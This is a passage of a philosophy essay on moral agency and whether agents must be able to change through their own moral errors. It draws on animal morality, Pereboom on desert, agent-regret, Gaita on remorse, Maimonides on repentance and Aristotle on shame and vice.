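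Rowlands replies that it is unclear how stepping back could give anyone control. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon 2024) explains that he calls this idea the "miracle-of-the-meta". If our motives can control us, so can our thoughts about them, and examining those thoughts in turn only postpones the problem. Rowlands also imagines that his wife has hypnotised him to feel an irresistible desire to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". He has a motive for mopping, but nobody could praise him for it. The example shows that someone can have a motive without controlling it, but a Kantian can agree, since wanting to mop isn't a moral motive. The argument about control is more serious, but it may prove too much. If reflection doesn't give humans control either, Rowlands needs another explanation of why they are responsible and Grace isn't.

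*Animal Morality*, by Schrynemakers, suggests a less radical defence. Animals can select among their motives unconsciously, which gives them enough control for moral norms to apply to them. But they aren't aware of their reasons *as* reasons, so they don't deserve praise or blame. On this view, Grace might have been torn between helping Eleanor and rejoining her own family, and have settled the conflict without reflecting on it.

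Rowlands calls animals like Grace "moral subjects", meaning that they sometimes act from moral considerations. He defines a moral agent as a moral subject that is also responsible for its motives and actions. He won't call animals moral agents because he thinks this would commit us to holding them responsible, as courts once did when they tried and executed animals for crimes. So he accepts the responsibility condition only because his definition includes it. If we instead define a moral agent as a being that can act for moral reasons and whose acts can be right or wrong, Grace meets the first condition, but it is harder to show that she meets the second. Rowlands thinks animals might act from malice as well as compassion, and that what they do can be good or bad even if they deserve no credit for it. But a Kantian could agree that an elephant's malice is bad and still deny that the elephant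 did wrong.

Delon doubts that there is a stable position between moral agents and moral patients. He appeals to a popular theory on which people are responsible for acts that show good or ill will towards others, whether or not they reflect on them. We often praise people for kindness that they never thought about. If Grace acted from real concern for Eleanor, the theory seems to imply that she is responsible too. If responsibility requires a deeper understanding of reasons, we may wonder whether Grace acted for a moral reason at all. Delon notes that this threatens Rowlands only if the good-will theory is right, and he considers two ways to save moral subjects, by saying that responsibility comes in degrees or that it has several kinds. The second seems promising, because Grace's help could be attributable to her as an expression of what she cares about, even though nobody could ask her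 to justify it.

Dorna Behdadi, in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, goes further and argues that some animals are moral agents. Behdadi thinks philosophers have focused too much on private mental abilities, and that moral agency is better understood as taking part in practices of holding one another responsible. Dogs at play may be an example. They bow to invite each other to play, and a dog that bites too hard may bow again before the game resumes, or find that the others won't play with it. Delon would describe the rules of such games as tacit but not moral. A defender of Behdadi can answer that people also enforce many moral norms without thinking about them. It remains unclear, though, whether the bitten dog is objecting to a wrong or just avoiding another bite.

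Even if Behdadi is right, these dogs aren't counterexamples to the responsibility condition, because their moral agency consists in being responsible to one another in some way. Rowlands's elephant is a bigger problem for that condition. We also have a practical reason to want his middle category. Delon cites research by Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, who found that people give less moral consideration to animals they see as harmful. If we started to regard wolves as wrongdoers, we might treat them even worse than we do now.

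### Wrongdoing without desert

Pereboom holds that even people who can reflect on their reasons perfectly well never deserve blame or praise in the basic sense, that is, simply for how they acted. He doesn't object to someone deserving a penalty in a less basic sense, for example because a fair system of rules prescribes it. But the justification for those rules must not depend on basic desert.

Pereboom's best-known argument, developed in *Living without Free Will* (2001) and *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), uses four cases in which a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain shortly beforehand so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill. In the second, they programmed him early in life to reason this way. In the third, his upbringing had the same effect, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic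 universe. In every case he responds to reasons and acts on desires that he endorses. Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly doesn't deserve blame in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him deserve it. He concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth case either.

Michael McKenna replies that if an ordinary man in a deterministic world can deserve blame, and the differences between the cases don't matter, perhaps the manipulated Plum deserves it too. This position is coherent, but it's hard to believe that Plum deserves blame in the first case. Pereboom adds that randomness is also a problem, because if our choices are partly random, we don't control them in the way that desert requires. He also thinks physics gives us little reason to believe that people can cause their choices independently of earlier events.

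If Pereboom is right, the ward doctor can still ask the nurse why she falsified the record and whether she thinks it was right. If her answer is poor, he can ask her to consider what the lie shows about her, apologise to the patient and change how she behaves. Pereboom thinks this kind of blame can legitimately aim to protect people she might harm, reconcile her with the patient she wronged, and help her become morally better. None of these aims requires that she deserve to suffer. So far as resentment and indignation assume that she does, Pereboom would replace them with disappointment, sorrow and moral concern.

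This may seem to treat the nurse as something to be managed, which P. F. Strawson feared would happen if we gave up the reactive attitudes. Brey distinguishes blame that people deserve from blame that we use to encourage better behaviour, and the second kind can sound like dog training. But Pereboom wants the nurse to change because she sees that she had good reason to tell the truth, so it would not be enough for the doctor to frighten her into honesty.

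Ishtiyaque Haji raises a more fundamental objection. If determinism means that the nurse couldn't have done otherwise, and if "ought" implies "can", then it isn't true that she ought to have told the truth. In that case she did nothing wrong, and Pereboom's view rules out moral agency as well as desert. Pereboom answers that her lie could still be morally bad, and that telling her she ought to be honest can be a way of recommending that she be honest from now on. This shows more clearly that the lie could be bad than that it could be wrong, and the same difficulty arose with Grace. A better reply may be to question whether wrongness requires an alternative. When the nurse's colleague was secretly ready to make her write the false dose, she couldn't have avoided writing it, but she wrote it for her own reasons, and that still seems wrong.

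Pereboom therefore rejects deserved blame, but moral change is one of the main purposes of the blame he keeps. This doesn't commit him to the change condition, because the nurse might still have done wrong even if nothing could ever make her more honest. In that case, the doctor would have less reason to talk to her and more reason to keep her away from patients.

### Which kinds of responsibility remain

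Floridi and Sanders's moral agents lack attributability, answerability and accountability. The pump is responsible only in the sense that it caused the overdose, even though engineers can correct it. Rowlands explicitly denies that animals are accountable, and his account implies that they are not answerable either, since Grace can't consider whether her reasons were good. He could still allow that her kindness is attributable to her, and Delon's argument gives him some reason to do so. Pereboom rejects accountability only where it depends on basic desert. He keeps answerability, can accept attributability, and still thinks we may ask wrongdoers to apologise and make amends.

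If the responsibility condition requires only answerability, it is compatible with Pereboom's view, and Floridi and Sanders's software doesn't refute it because the software doesn't act for moral reasons. Grace is the difficult case because she would be a counterexample if compassion she can't examine is enough for acting on a moral reason, and if an animal acting from malice could do something wrong, not merely something bad.

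## Moral error, remorse and what counts as being changed by a mistake

Before asking whether the change condition is true, we need to know which errors and changes count as moral.

### Five kinds of error

A nurse who misreads the dose on a patient's chart makes a factual mistake. It is also a moral error if it comes from a moral fault, such as not caring enough about the patient to look twice. If she looked as carefully as anyone could expect and a smudge misled her, she may need to learn something about reading charts, but not about morality.

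Now suppose she reads the chart correctly and follows every procedure, but the pharmacy has mislabelled the vial. She still gives the man ten times his dose, and she may feel terrible about it, but the harm is blameless, so she has no fault to correct.

The false entry in the record could be any of three kinds of moral error, depending on her state of mind. It was weakness of will if she knew she ought to write down the true dose and meant to do it, but then pictured the disciplinary hearing and lost her nerve. It was moral ignorance if she trained on a ward where the senior staff sincerely taught that it is kinder not to worry anyone about an error that did no harm, and so she wrote the false figure with a clear conscience. It came from settled bad values if she fully understands why the man and his doctor needed the truth, but cares much more about her job than about her patients and sees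 nothing in this to regret.

These three nurses would need to change in different ways. The weak-willed nurse already accepts the standard she broke, so she can regret the lie as soon as the panic passes. The ignorant nurse can't regret it until she learns that it was wrong, and she may not learn this from the lie itself, since hiding a harmless error will seem as kind to her afterwards as it did before. She may need a colleague to argue with her, or to see a later patient harmed because a doctor trusted a false record. The nurse with bad values seems the least able to learn from the lie, because she is troubled only by bad results for herself. Aristotle says in one place that self-indulgent people have no regrets, but in another that bad people are full of them.

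But she isn't automatically a counterexample to the change condition, which requires only that some moral error of her own could change her. She might care nothing for her patients but love her daughter, and be deeply changed by letting her daughter down.

### Regret, guilt, shame and remorse

In "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) adds that the driver is sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child darts out. Williams would still expect the driver to feel something like self-reproach, and he calls this feeling agent-regret. A passenger can regret that the child died, but only the driver can regret having killed the child.

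Williams thinks agent-regret also moves people to act differently. If an insurance company compensated the family, the passenger might feel that everything possible had been done, while the driver would probably still want to do something for them himself. Wojtowicz (2018), in *Bernard Williams on regarding one's own action purely externally*, points out that knowing you did it isn't enough for agent-regret. In his example, Maddie accidentally smashes Zack's vase. She may be sorry that she smashed it, or she may say only that it's a shame the vase got smashed, and be content if an insurer pays. She knows she did it in either case, but in the second she regards her act as she would anyone else's. We might think less of Maddie for this, but not of an old man who looks back in the same way on carving his name into a tree as a boy.

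Williams holds that agent-regret involves the thought "how much better if it had been otherwise". *Reasons for Regret* argues that the thought is instead "how much better if I had done otherwise", and that people can think this about deliberate, weak-willed and accidental acts alike. On either account, agent-regret need not make anyone better. *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* argues that Williams had found a kind of regret that is essentially about the past, whereas people often suppose that the purpose of regret is to help us decide better next time. The lorry driver has no bad decision to learn from. He may think of himself for the rest of his life as someone who killed a child, which would greatly change how he sees himself without correcting any fault.

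The other emotions that follow a wrong differ in what they are about and in what they tend to make people do:

| Emotion | What the nurse feels bad about | What it tends to move her to do |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | The man received an overdose | Wish it undone, and hope that someone looks after him |
| Agent-regret | She gave it to him, whether or not she was at fault | Do something for him herself, even if the hospital pays |
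| Guilt | She did wrong by lying | Confess, apologise and make amends |
| Shame | The lie shows her to be a coward | Hide, or try to become braver |
| Remorse | What she did to this particular man | Face him, ask his forgiveness and try to repair the harm |

People don't separate these words so sharply in ordinary speech, so philosophers who do are partly stipulating their meanings. Mason (2015), in *What is the Virtuous Emotional Response to our Wrongdoing?*, says he wants definitions clear enough to work with rather than a faithful record of usage. Guilt and remorse are the hardest to distinguish. Fetterolf (2014), in *Remorse*, argues that remorse is distinctively moral because it focuses on the people directly affected by the act. Guilt may be closer to blame, and Yuan (2026), in *The Obligation to Feel Remorse*, reports that Stephen Darwall groups it with resentment and blame. If the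 nurse apologises mainly to stop feeling guilty, a pill that removed the feeling would do just as well. The pill wouldn't help if she felt remorse, because her concern would be for the man.

Mason thinks we ought to feel bad after doing wrong because this is part of respecting others and valuing our own ethical standing, not because it produces good results. He therefore rejects the view that feeling bad is pointless and that a wrongdoer should simply make amends and behave better in future. If he is right, remorse can be the right response even when it doesn't change anyone, so the fact that wrongdoers ought to feel remorse can't by itself establish the change condition.

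### Gaita on remorse as understanding

Gaita gives remorse a more fundamental role in *Good and Evil*, describing it as coming to recognise that another person is real "through the shock of wronging her". He compares it to grief, in which the shock comes from losing someone. For Gaita, remorse is therefore a painful way of understanding what one has done to somebody.

He supports this with parodies. A murderer horrified by what he did may cry, "My God, what have I done?" Gaita tries completing the thought as various moral theories would: I have been a traitor to reason, or I have violated a principle I freely chose. He thinks these sound absurd because they leave out the victim, the person who haunts a remorseful murderer. Similarly, if the nurse felt remorse, she would be horrified that she left this man lying there with enough sedative in him to stop his breathing and told nobody who could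 have helped, not that she broke the hospital's policy on records.

Gaita also argues that we can't make sense of a serious wrong unless we can make sense of remorse for it. His example comes from Peter Singer, who asks whether failing to give money to Oxfam is morally different from going to India and shooting a few peasants. Singer concludes that it would be too harsh to call the failure murder, but Gaita takes him to be suggesting that a saint might judge himself that way. Gaita imagines a man about to hang himself because he forgot to renew his payments to Oxfam and can't live with being a multiple murderer. We would think he had lost his mind. If he had really shot the peasants, we might still think suicide was wrong, but we would understand his despair. Gaita concludes that the two acts can't be morally the same, because part of what we mean by the seriousness of murder is that it could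 drive a murderer to such despair.

The argument depends on whether remorse would make sense, not on whether anyone feels it, so a killer who feels none has still done wrong. But people can be mistaken about when remorse would make sense. Gaita says that slave owners in the American South didn't find it intelligible that they should feel remorse for raping an enslaved girl, and he agrees that what they did was evil. Singer could say that we are similarly blind to people starving far away. Gaita accepts that our sense of what calls for remorse can change, but he doesn't think that assenting to the conclusion of a philosophical argument is enough to make a missed donation a fit object of remorse. He may be right about how people change their minds, but that doesn't tell us whether he or Singer is correct.

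Backström (2026), in *Minstrel Shows and Murderous Tautologies*, denies that slave owners were blind in this way. They forbade enslaved people to learn to read, which would have been pointless if they had really thought of them as animals. White audiences at minstrel shows wanted performers in blackface to caricature black people, and Backström argues that they would not have needed the caricature if they had really seen black people that way. He thinks the slave owners knew they were wronging human beings and denied it to avoid remorse. The nurse may be doing the same if she avoids walking past the man's bed. If so, remorse would stop her from evading what she already knows about him rather than teach her something new.

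The most general objection to Gaita is that remorse follows moral understanding and so can't be part of it. The nurse can't feel remorse for the lie unless she already believes that it was wrong. Gaita agrees, but he thinks our ideas of wronging someone and of remorse still depend on each other, and that neither is more basic. He borrows a comparison from Wittgenstein. We pity someone because we see that he is in pain, but it doesn't follow that we could have had our concept of pain if people had never responded to one another's pain with pity. Gaita admits that his account is an interpretation of one common understanding of morality, and that philosophy can't prove that everyone must share it.

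The reply is a good one about our shared concepts, but the change condition is about individuals. A person who never felt pity could grow up among people who did, and learn from them to recognise pain and call an ambulance. Perhaps someone incapable of remorse could learn about wrongdoing in a similar way. Schacht (1996) observes in *Reply* that Gaita simply defines remorse as "the pained recognition of one's guilt". That definition guarantees that anyone who feels remorse recognises her guilt, but it leaves open whether someone could recognise her guilt without feeling remorse.

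Gaita also makes the stronger claim about individuals. Kovalczyk dos Santos (2018) explains in *Raimond Gaita e a compreensão da moralidade* that, for Gaita, a killer incapable of remorse may know how he killed and that his victim is dead, but doesn't properly understand what it is to take a life. If that is true, and every moral agent must have this understanding, then every moral agent must be capable of remorse. But such a killer may understand enough to be a moral agent, even if he understands less than other people do. Like the cruel man who can't regret his cruelty, he may still be able to treat his victim's terror as a reason to stop.

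Remorse can also occur without blame. A Dutch woman told a television interviewer that during the war she had sheltered three Jews, but asked them to leave after some days because she was part of a plot to kill Hitler and their presence put it at risk. The Nazis soon caught and murdered them. She said she hated Hitler most of all for making a murderess of her. Gaita thinks nobody could accuse her of anything, but that her remorse is lucid. He also thinks she is responsible, in the sense that neither she nor anyone else should evade the meaning of what she did. Williams, by contrast, thinks a person can rationally feel remorse only for what she did voluntarily. If Gaita is right, a person could be changed by remorse for her own act even though it would be unfair to hold her accountable for it.

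### Four depths of change

Remorse doesn't always change people much. *Evil*, an essay on Gaita, includes its writer's account of his own divorce. He doesn't regret the divorce but is full of remorse for the pain he caused his first wife. He hopes that this remorse has affected how he behaves in his second marriage, but admits that he has fallen into harmful habits not radically different from the old ones. This is only one man's account of himself, but many people could say something similar. To describe such cases, it helps to separate four things that an error might change.

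The shallowest change is in behaviour. After the overdose, the nurse might start recording every dose correctly only because she is nervous, without having any view about why she does it.

She might also adopt a new rule, such as "always record the dose you actually gave". A rule covers more cases than a habit, including drugs she has never used before. But this rule wouldn't require her to report that a patient fell out of bed while she was on the phone, because no dose is involved.

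If the nurse understands why the lie was wrong, she will see that she should report the fall too. The man's doctor needed the truth to protect him, and the man was entitled to know what she had done to him. Both reasons apply equally to a patient who has fallen. Philosophers usually define moral understanding as a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, and Waggoner (2025), in *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, adds that it deepens as a person grasps more of the reasons. It is more than knowing that the act was wrong, which the nurse could know because a manager she trusts told her so.

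Finally, her character might change, so that she cares more about her patients and less about her own record, notices sooner when a patient is at risk, and finds it easier to tell the truth when she might suffer for it.

A person needn't go through these changes in order. The weak-willed nurse understood why the lie was wrong before she told it, so she needs a firmer character. Another nurse might become kinder after hurting someone without ever being able to explain what was wrong with what she did. The ignorant nurse mainly needs understanding, and may need little else, since she was already trying to be kind.

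A change in moral understanding or in character is clearly a moral change. Better behaviour alone isn't, and neither is a new rule that someone adopts only to protect themselves. Defenders of the change condition could therefore mean that a moral agent must be able to learn from its wrongs, or they could mean something more demanding, that it must be able to improve in character through them.

### Four questions to ask about a change

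It is often hard to tell whether someone's error has changed her in the way that the condition requires. Four questions help:

1. Did the error cause the change?
2. Is the content of the change moral?
3. Did the agent's own recognition of the error produce it?
4. Does it last in new situations?

The nurse might become more honest in the month after the overdose because she has fallen in love with a scrupulously honest man. She would have changed morally, but not because of her lie.

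The lie might also teach her that nobody compares the records with the vials, and so make her a more skilful liar. Her error caused that change, but she only learned a fact about the hospital. The case is harder if getting away with the lie makes her care less about honesty. That is a moral change caused by her own wrong, but it is a change for the worse. Defenders of the change condition presumably don't want to count it, because then a man who became a little crueller with every cruel act, and could never become kinder, would satisfy their condition. They should say that a moral agent's errors must be able to make the agent morally better.

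The question about recognition excludes changes that bypass the agent's understanding. If the hospital discovered the lie and a surgeon altered her brain so that she couldn't write a false figure, the error would have led to a lasting change. But the change wouldn't have come from her seeing what she had done. Someone else can help her see it. If the doctor tells her what might have happened to the man, and she is appalled because she realises the doctor is right, the recognition is still her own.

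The last question is how far the change reaches and how long it lasts. If she is honest about doses but lies about the fall, or is honest for a fortnight and then forgets, the change was narrow or brief, but it might still have been real. People sincerely repent of drinking and drink again, and it would be harsh to say that none of them had changed at all. A change that lasts in new situations is good evidence of new understanding or a new character, but its failure to last doesn't prove that nothing changed.

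### Maimonides's test

Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and legal scholar, proposed a test for complete repentance in his Laws of Repentance. In the translation in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Repentance*, a person passes if he meets the situation in which he sinned, is able to commit the same sin again, and abstains because of his repentance, not from fear or lack of strength. The example is a man who had a forbidden affair and is later alone with the same woman in the same country, still in love with her and still physically capable, but holds back. Maimonides was following the Talmud. In the passage in Sefaria's *How do we make Teshuvah?*, Rav Yehuda specifies the same woman, the same time and the same place.

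The nurse might give a patient too much sedative at the end of another long shift. He seems to be breathing normally, nobody else has noticed, and she is just as afraid for her job as she was before. If she writes down the true dose and calls the doctor this time, that would be evidence that her earlier mistake changed her.

That would be much better evidence than a spotless record in an office job. Someone who has no chance or reason to lie about a dose shows little by not lying. Maimonides's test keeps the opportunity and temptation the same, so any difference in what she does is more likely to come from a difference in her.

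But an observer couldn't be sure why the nurse told the truth. She might have heard that the hospital now checks the vials. Abstaining out of fear doesn't count under the test, so an observer has to know her motive to tell whether she has passed. Maimonides says that the penitent's resolve must be such that God, who knows what is hidden, would testify that he will never return to the sin. The nurse's colleagues can only look for occasions when she had nothing to fear from lying.

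The test also suits some errors better than others. The man in the example still desires the woman, so he has gained the strength to resist, which is what a weak-willed person lacks. The ignorant nurse might have no temptation to overcome once she understood why patients should hear about harmless errors. The nurse who cared only about her job might no longer be tempted either if she came to care more about her patients. Her change would be deeper, but she could never be in quite the same situation again, because what she wanted was part of that situation.

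Abstaining in the same situation also doesn't show what someone would do in a different one. The man might resist this woman and then start an affair with another. To find out whether the nurse had become more honest in general, we would also need to know what she did about the fall.

For Maimonides, repentance requires more than passing the test. The sinner must also regret the past, resolve in his heart not to sin again and confess aloud. Confessing without the resolve, he writes, is like taking a ritual bath while holding a dead lizard, which makes the bather impure again. A sinner who wronged another person must also pay what he owes and ask that person's forgiveness, going back with friends if the first request fails. So the nurse could still owe the man an apology after thirty years of recording every dose truthfully.

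He doesn't treat passing the test as necessary for repentance either. He advises penitents to keep away from whatever led them to sin, and anyone who follows this advice may never face the test. He also accepts the repentance of a man too old to repeat his sins, though he ranks it lower, and even repentance on the day of death. If the nurse understood on her deathbed what she had done to her patient, and was sorry for his sake, her error would have changed her, even though she could never record another dose.

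## Virtue ethics: how mistakes form character

The man in Maimonides's example still loves the woman but holds back. Aristotle would call him self-controlled and rank him below a man who no longer wanted the affair. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, is the founding work of Western virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than from duties or results. Virtue ethicists have a lot to say about how people become good, and some give shame and regret a large part in it, so their work is a natural place to look for an argument for the change condition.

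### Virtue, vice and the states in between

Annas (2023) summarises the Aristotelian view of virtue. A virtue is a lasting disposition to act reliably in certain ways, such as bravely or generously, and a person gets it by learning to think, decide, act and feel in those ways. The feelings matter because two people can do the same thing and still differ in character. Imagine four nurses, each of whom has given a patient too much sedative and knows that the truth may cost her her job:

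| State of character | What she thinks she should do | What she wants to do | What she records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Tell the truth | Tell the truth | The true dose |
| Self-control | Tell the truth | Partly to lie | The true dose |
| Weakness | Tell the truth | Partly to lie | A false dose |
| Vice | Protect herself | Lie | A false dose |

Aristotle discusses self-control and weakness mostly in connection with bodily pleasures such as eating and drinking, so these nurses stretch his terms a little.

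Socrates thought weakness was impossible because nobody acts against what she judges best, so a nurse who lies must be ignorant of something. Aristotle replies in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that this plainly contradicts what we observe, and he distinguishes two ways of being weak. One nurse might decide to record the true dose and then fail to stand by her decision, while another is so frightened that she writes the false one before thinking. Aristotle thinks the nurse who decided and gave in is worse, because it took a weaker emotion to make her act wrongly.

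Unlike a weak person, the vicious nurse does what she has chosen and thinks she is right to do it. Aristotle compares a weak person to a city that has good laws but ignores them, and a vicious person to a city that has bad laws and follows them.

### Learning by doing

Aristotle says in *Book 2* that people acquire intellectual virtues mainly from teaching, but moral virtues from habit. A stone can't be trained to move upwards, even if someone throws it into the air ten thousand times. People don't have moral virtues by nature, but they can acquire them through practice. They become just by doing just things, in the same way that they become builders by building.

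Aristotle's claim that we become just by doing just things looks circular, because it seems we must already be just to do them. He answers that a person can write a grammatical sentence without knowing grammar, by luck or because a teacher told her what to write. Similarly, a student nurse who reports her mistake because her supervisor is watching has done the honest thing, but she hasn't done it as an honest person would. For that she would have to know what she was doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. She can come to act this way only by first doing honest things many times. Aristotle compares people who discuss virtue instead of practicing it to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then do nothing the doctor says.

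Practice also makes people worse. Playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones, and a nurse who has hidden one overdose will probably find the next one easier to hide. This complicates using Aristotle to defend the change condition. On his account, wrongdoing changes the wrongdoer, but merely repeating it makes her worse. Any improvement must come from how she responds to her errors.

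### Regret and shame

Aristotle discusses one such response when he asks which acts are involuntary. One of his examples is a man who kills someone with a drink meant to save him, which is close to the case of the nurse with the mislabelled vial. Aristotle thinks an act done because of ignorance is involuntary only if the agent is pained by it and repents. If the nurse shrugs when she hears what was in the vial, he would call her act "not voluntary", a separate category for acts that are done because of ignorance but not regretted.

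It seems odd that her feelings on Tuesday could affect what kind of act she did on Monday. Perhaps the best explanation is that regret would show that the overdose went against everything she wanted, while a shrug would show that it didn't matter much to her. If so, her regret is evidence of the character she already has and doesn't improve it.

Aristotle restricts this excuse to ignorance of the circumstances. He says that all wicked people are ignorant of what they ought to do, and are blamed for that ignorance. So he would not excuse the nurse who sincerely believes it is kinder to hide harmless errors, even if she is horrified after someone argues her out of that belief.

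Aristotle's remarks about shame come closer to supporting the change condition. In Book 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes shame as a kind of fear of dishonour and says it suits the young. They make many mistakes because they live by their feelings, but shame restrains them. Nobody would praise an older person for being prone to shame, he says, because an older person shouldn't be doing anything to be ashamed of. He therefore denies that shame is a virtue. At most it is conditionally good, in that a good man would be ashamed if he did something disgraceful.

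Aristotle denies that shame is a virtue partly because it is more like a feeling than a settled state, since people who are ashamed blush. Raymond, in *Shame and Virtue in Aristotle*, finds this argument unpersuasive as it stands, because feeling ashamed on one occasion is different from having a sense of shame, which is a lasting disposition. Aristotle himself praises people who have the right amount of it and places them between the bashful, who are ashamed of everything, and the shameless. Raymond thinks Aristotle has better reasons for his conclusion, including that a virtue must lead to deliberate decisions, but he also argues that shame plays a significant part in a virtuous person's life.

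Shame in this sense can restrain people before they have done wrong. A student nurse who imagines her teacher finding a false entry may blush and write the true one instead. Aristotle says the young need shame because they err often, but the shame that restrains them needn't follow an error of their own.

### Curzer's painful path

Howard Curzer's *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue* (2002) is the most ambitious attempt to build these remarks into a theory of moral development. Curzer thinks it is easy to see how people get into the habit of acting well by doing it. He finds it mysterious how they learn to tell which acts are virtuous, and how they come to want to do them for their own sake.

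Myles Burnyeat's classic answer is that people learn through pleasure. A learner needs somebody to tell her what is noble and just, but she also needs guidance in doing it, because she can discover for herself that what she heard is true only by acting on it. A student nurse might admit small mistakes at first because her teacher insists on it, then find that she enjoys being someone patients can trust, and eventually be honest because she loves honesty.

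Curzer raises several objections. Aristotle says that painful things stop being painful once people are used to them, but that doesn't make them pleasant. Learners also have the wrong feelings, so they will often dislike acting well, as someone who is too frightened dislikes standing firm in battle. Burnyeat thinks the virtuous person's pleasure comes from doing a noble act for its own sake. If the learner's pleasure is of this kind, she must already want to act nobly for its own sake before she can feel it, so the pleasure can't create that desire. Curzer adds that good acts are often unpleasant even for good people. Aristotle admits this about courage, which can involve wounds and death, and Curzer gives the examples of punishing one's own child and listening politely to a bore.

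In place of pleasure, Curzer proposes a series of stages in which people learn mostly from the pain of having acted badly:

1. Punishment. Most people begin by avoiding bad acts only because they are afraid of what will happen to them. Some of them internalise the punishment and start to feel ashamed of the wrong itself. They now want to act well for its own sake, but often don't know how.
2. Shame. They do something bad, someone shows them that it was bad, and they are ashamed. In this way they find out which acts are virtuous. They still often fail to do them, so they have reached weakness.
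3. Regret over acts. Because regret is painful, they try to avoid it by behaving better, until this becomes a habit. They are now self-controlled.
4. Regret over passions. They act well but still have bad desires and feelings, and they regret these too. Gradually their feelings come to match their actions.
5. Teaching. They learn why virtuous acts are virtuous. Only people who already have good habits can benefit from this.

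Punishment alone would only improve behaviour, the shallowest of the four depths of change, but by the end a person's understanding and character have changed.

Curzer says he attributes these stages to Aristotle somewhat speculatively, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Aristotle and the Virtues*, also calls the book's account of moral development more speculative than the rest. Some of the stages have better support than others. Aristotle says that most people respond to punishment rather than argument, that shame restrains the young, and that weak people are curable because they have regrets. But he never sets out the whole sequence, and Curzer can only presume that self-controlled people improve by regretting their passions. The closest passage in Aristotle may be a remark in Book 9 about someone who wishes he hadn't enjoyed what he did, but it is about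 bad people.

Curzer's case against Burnyeat is also less conclusive than it looks. He considers the reply that many learners are already somewhat virtuous, and so find good acts somewhat pleasant. He answers that the pleasure would have to outweigh the pain, but it isn't clear why. A student nurse might hate almost everything about confessing a mistake, and yet enjoy being able to look the patient in the eye afterwards. She might learn more about honesty from that small pleasure than from her embarrassment. Presumably people learn from both pleasure and pain.

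For the change condition, it doesn't matter much which of them interprets Aristotle correctly. Burnyeat's account only needs to be coherent to explain how the nurse who had good teachers and never told a serious lie could have become honest.

### Do bad people have regrets?

Only people who mind having done wrong can follow Curzer's path. Aristotle says in *Book 7* that the intemperate person, who pursues excessive pleasures by choice, is incurable because he stands by his choice and so is unlikely to repent. Aristotle compares vice to dropsy, which is continuous, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes and goes. He adds that vicious people, unlike weak-willed people, are unaware of their condition.

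But in *Book 9* he describes bad people as miserable and at war with themselves. They look for company because when they are alone they remember the terrible things they have done and expect to do more. Some kill themselves. He concludes that bad people are full of regret. The Greek word is not entirely clear, and the translations collected by the quotations website WIST include "remorse", "repentance" and, in Harris Rackham's 1934 version, "always changing their minds". If Rackham is right, the contradiction is a little less stark, but a man who can't bear to be alone with his memories is still very different from one who stands by everything he did.

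Solis (2025), in *Curable and Incurable Vice in Aristotle*, reviews several attempts to combine Aristotle's two descriptions of the bad person. Sarah Broadie suggests that the bad person's better wishes are idle, like a wish to be immortal, so they never interfere with what he does. Solis replies that in Book 9 these wishes pull against his appetites and might sometimes win. Jozef Müller thinks that bad people have no real idea of the good and follow whatever seems pleasant at the time, which makes it hard to see how they could resemble a city that keeps its laws. Terence Irwin and Thomas Brickhouse think vice gets worse with age. On their account, the bad person begins as a disciplined pleasure-seeker, but his appetites grow until they wreck his plans, and he regrets his lost discipline. Solis doubts that this regret would drive anyone to suicide.

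His own solution is that Aristotle is describing two kinds of bad people. Those who regret nothing they have done are incurable, and those who regret some of it are curable. He finds support in a passage about friendship, where Aristotle asks whether we should drop a friend who has become bad. Aristotle answers that we should only if the friend is incurable. If the friend can still reform, we should help him save his character, even more than we would help him save his property. This advice would make no sense if all bad people were incurable.

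Solis explains the difference with two characters, Igor and Connor. Both grew up indulging themselves, and both came to believe that a good life consists largely of pleasure. Igor never encountered anything better. All his beliefs and desires about how to live now agree, so none of them conflict with what he does.

Connor once went on holiday to a place where people shunned overindulgence and the law forbade it. At first he restrained himself to fit in, but with practice and some instruction from his companions he came to value moderation. When he went home he had little reason to keep it up, and his old habits returned. He still wishes to be moderate, but the wish no longer affects what he does. When he gets what he wants, he feels dissatisfied and disgusted and can't say why. He avoids thinking about the past and dreads what he will do next. Connor is curable, and his wish to be moderate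 is the only decent thing in him.

This is a good explanation of how someone can live badly and be tormented by it. It also shows how little an error can do on its own. Igor and Connor do much the same things, but only Connor is troubled by what he does, because he judges it disgusting by a standard he learned from other people's example and teaching, not from his errors.

The explanation of incurability is less convincing. Before his holiday, Connor was presumably as free of regret as Igor is, so by Solis's criterion he was incurable just before he began to change. Solis says in a footnote that some catastrophe might reform even an extremely bad person, and that his criterion is meant for most circumstances. But then Igor's lack of regret shows only that he is very unlikely to change. The change condition is about whether he could change, and perhaps an experience like Connor's holiday would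 be enough to change him.

Di Muzio (2000), in *Aristotle on Improving One's Character*, argues that when Aristotle calls self-indulgent people incurable, he means that nobody else can change them by persuasion or punishment. On this reading, incurable vice need not be permanent, because these people might still change themselves, just as a disease that no doctor can cure may clear up by itself.

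The main obstacle is a passage in Book 3 where Aristotle says that an unjust man will not become just merely by wishing to, any more than a sick man becomes well by wishing. Di Muzio can accept this, since a sick man who can't wish himself better may still recover slowly. But Aristotle then compares the unjust man to someone who has thrown a stone and can't get it back, and says it is no longer possible for such people not to be unjust. Most interpreters take him to mean that they stay bad for life. Di Muzio thinks this is a misreading, and that Aristotle may mean only that they can't stop being unjust at will.

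Di Muzio also has to explain why an incurable person would start to reform, given that such a person stands by his choices and is unaware of his own vice. He argues that Aristotle's psychology allows this, even though a bad man's desires come from his bad character. Reform could start from a forgotten wish like Connor's, but a man with such a wish would probably have regrets, and then Solis wouldn't call him incurable.

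If Di Muzio is right that Aristotle's incurable people can still change, they are not counterexamples to the change condition. But if they can't, as the traditional reading holds, it matters whether they are nevertheless moral agents.

### Virtue as a skill

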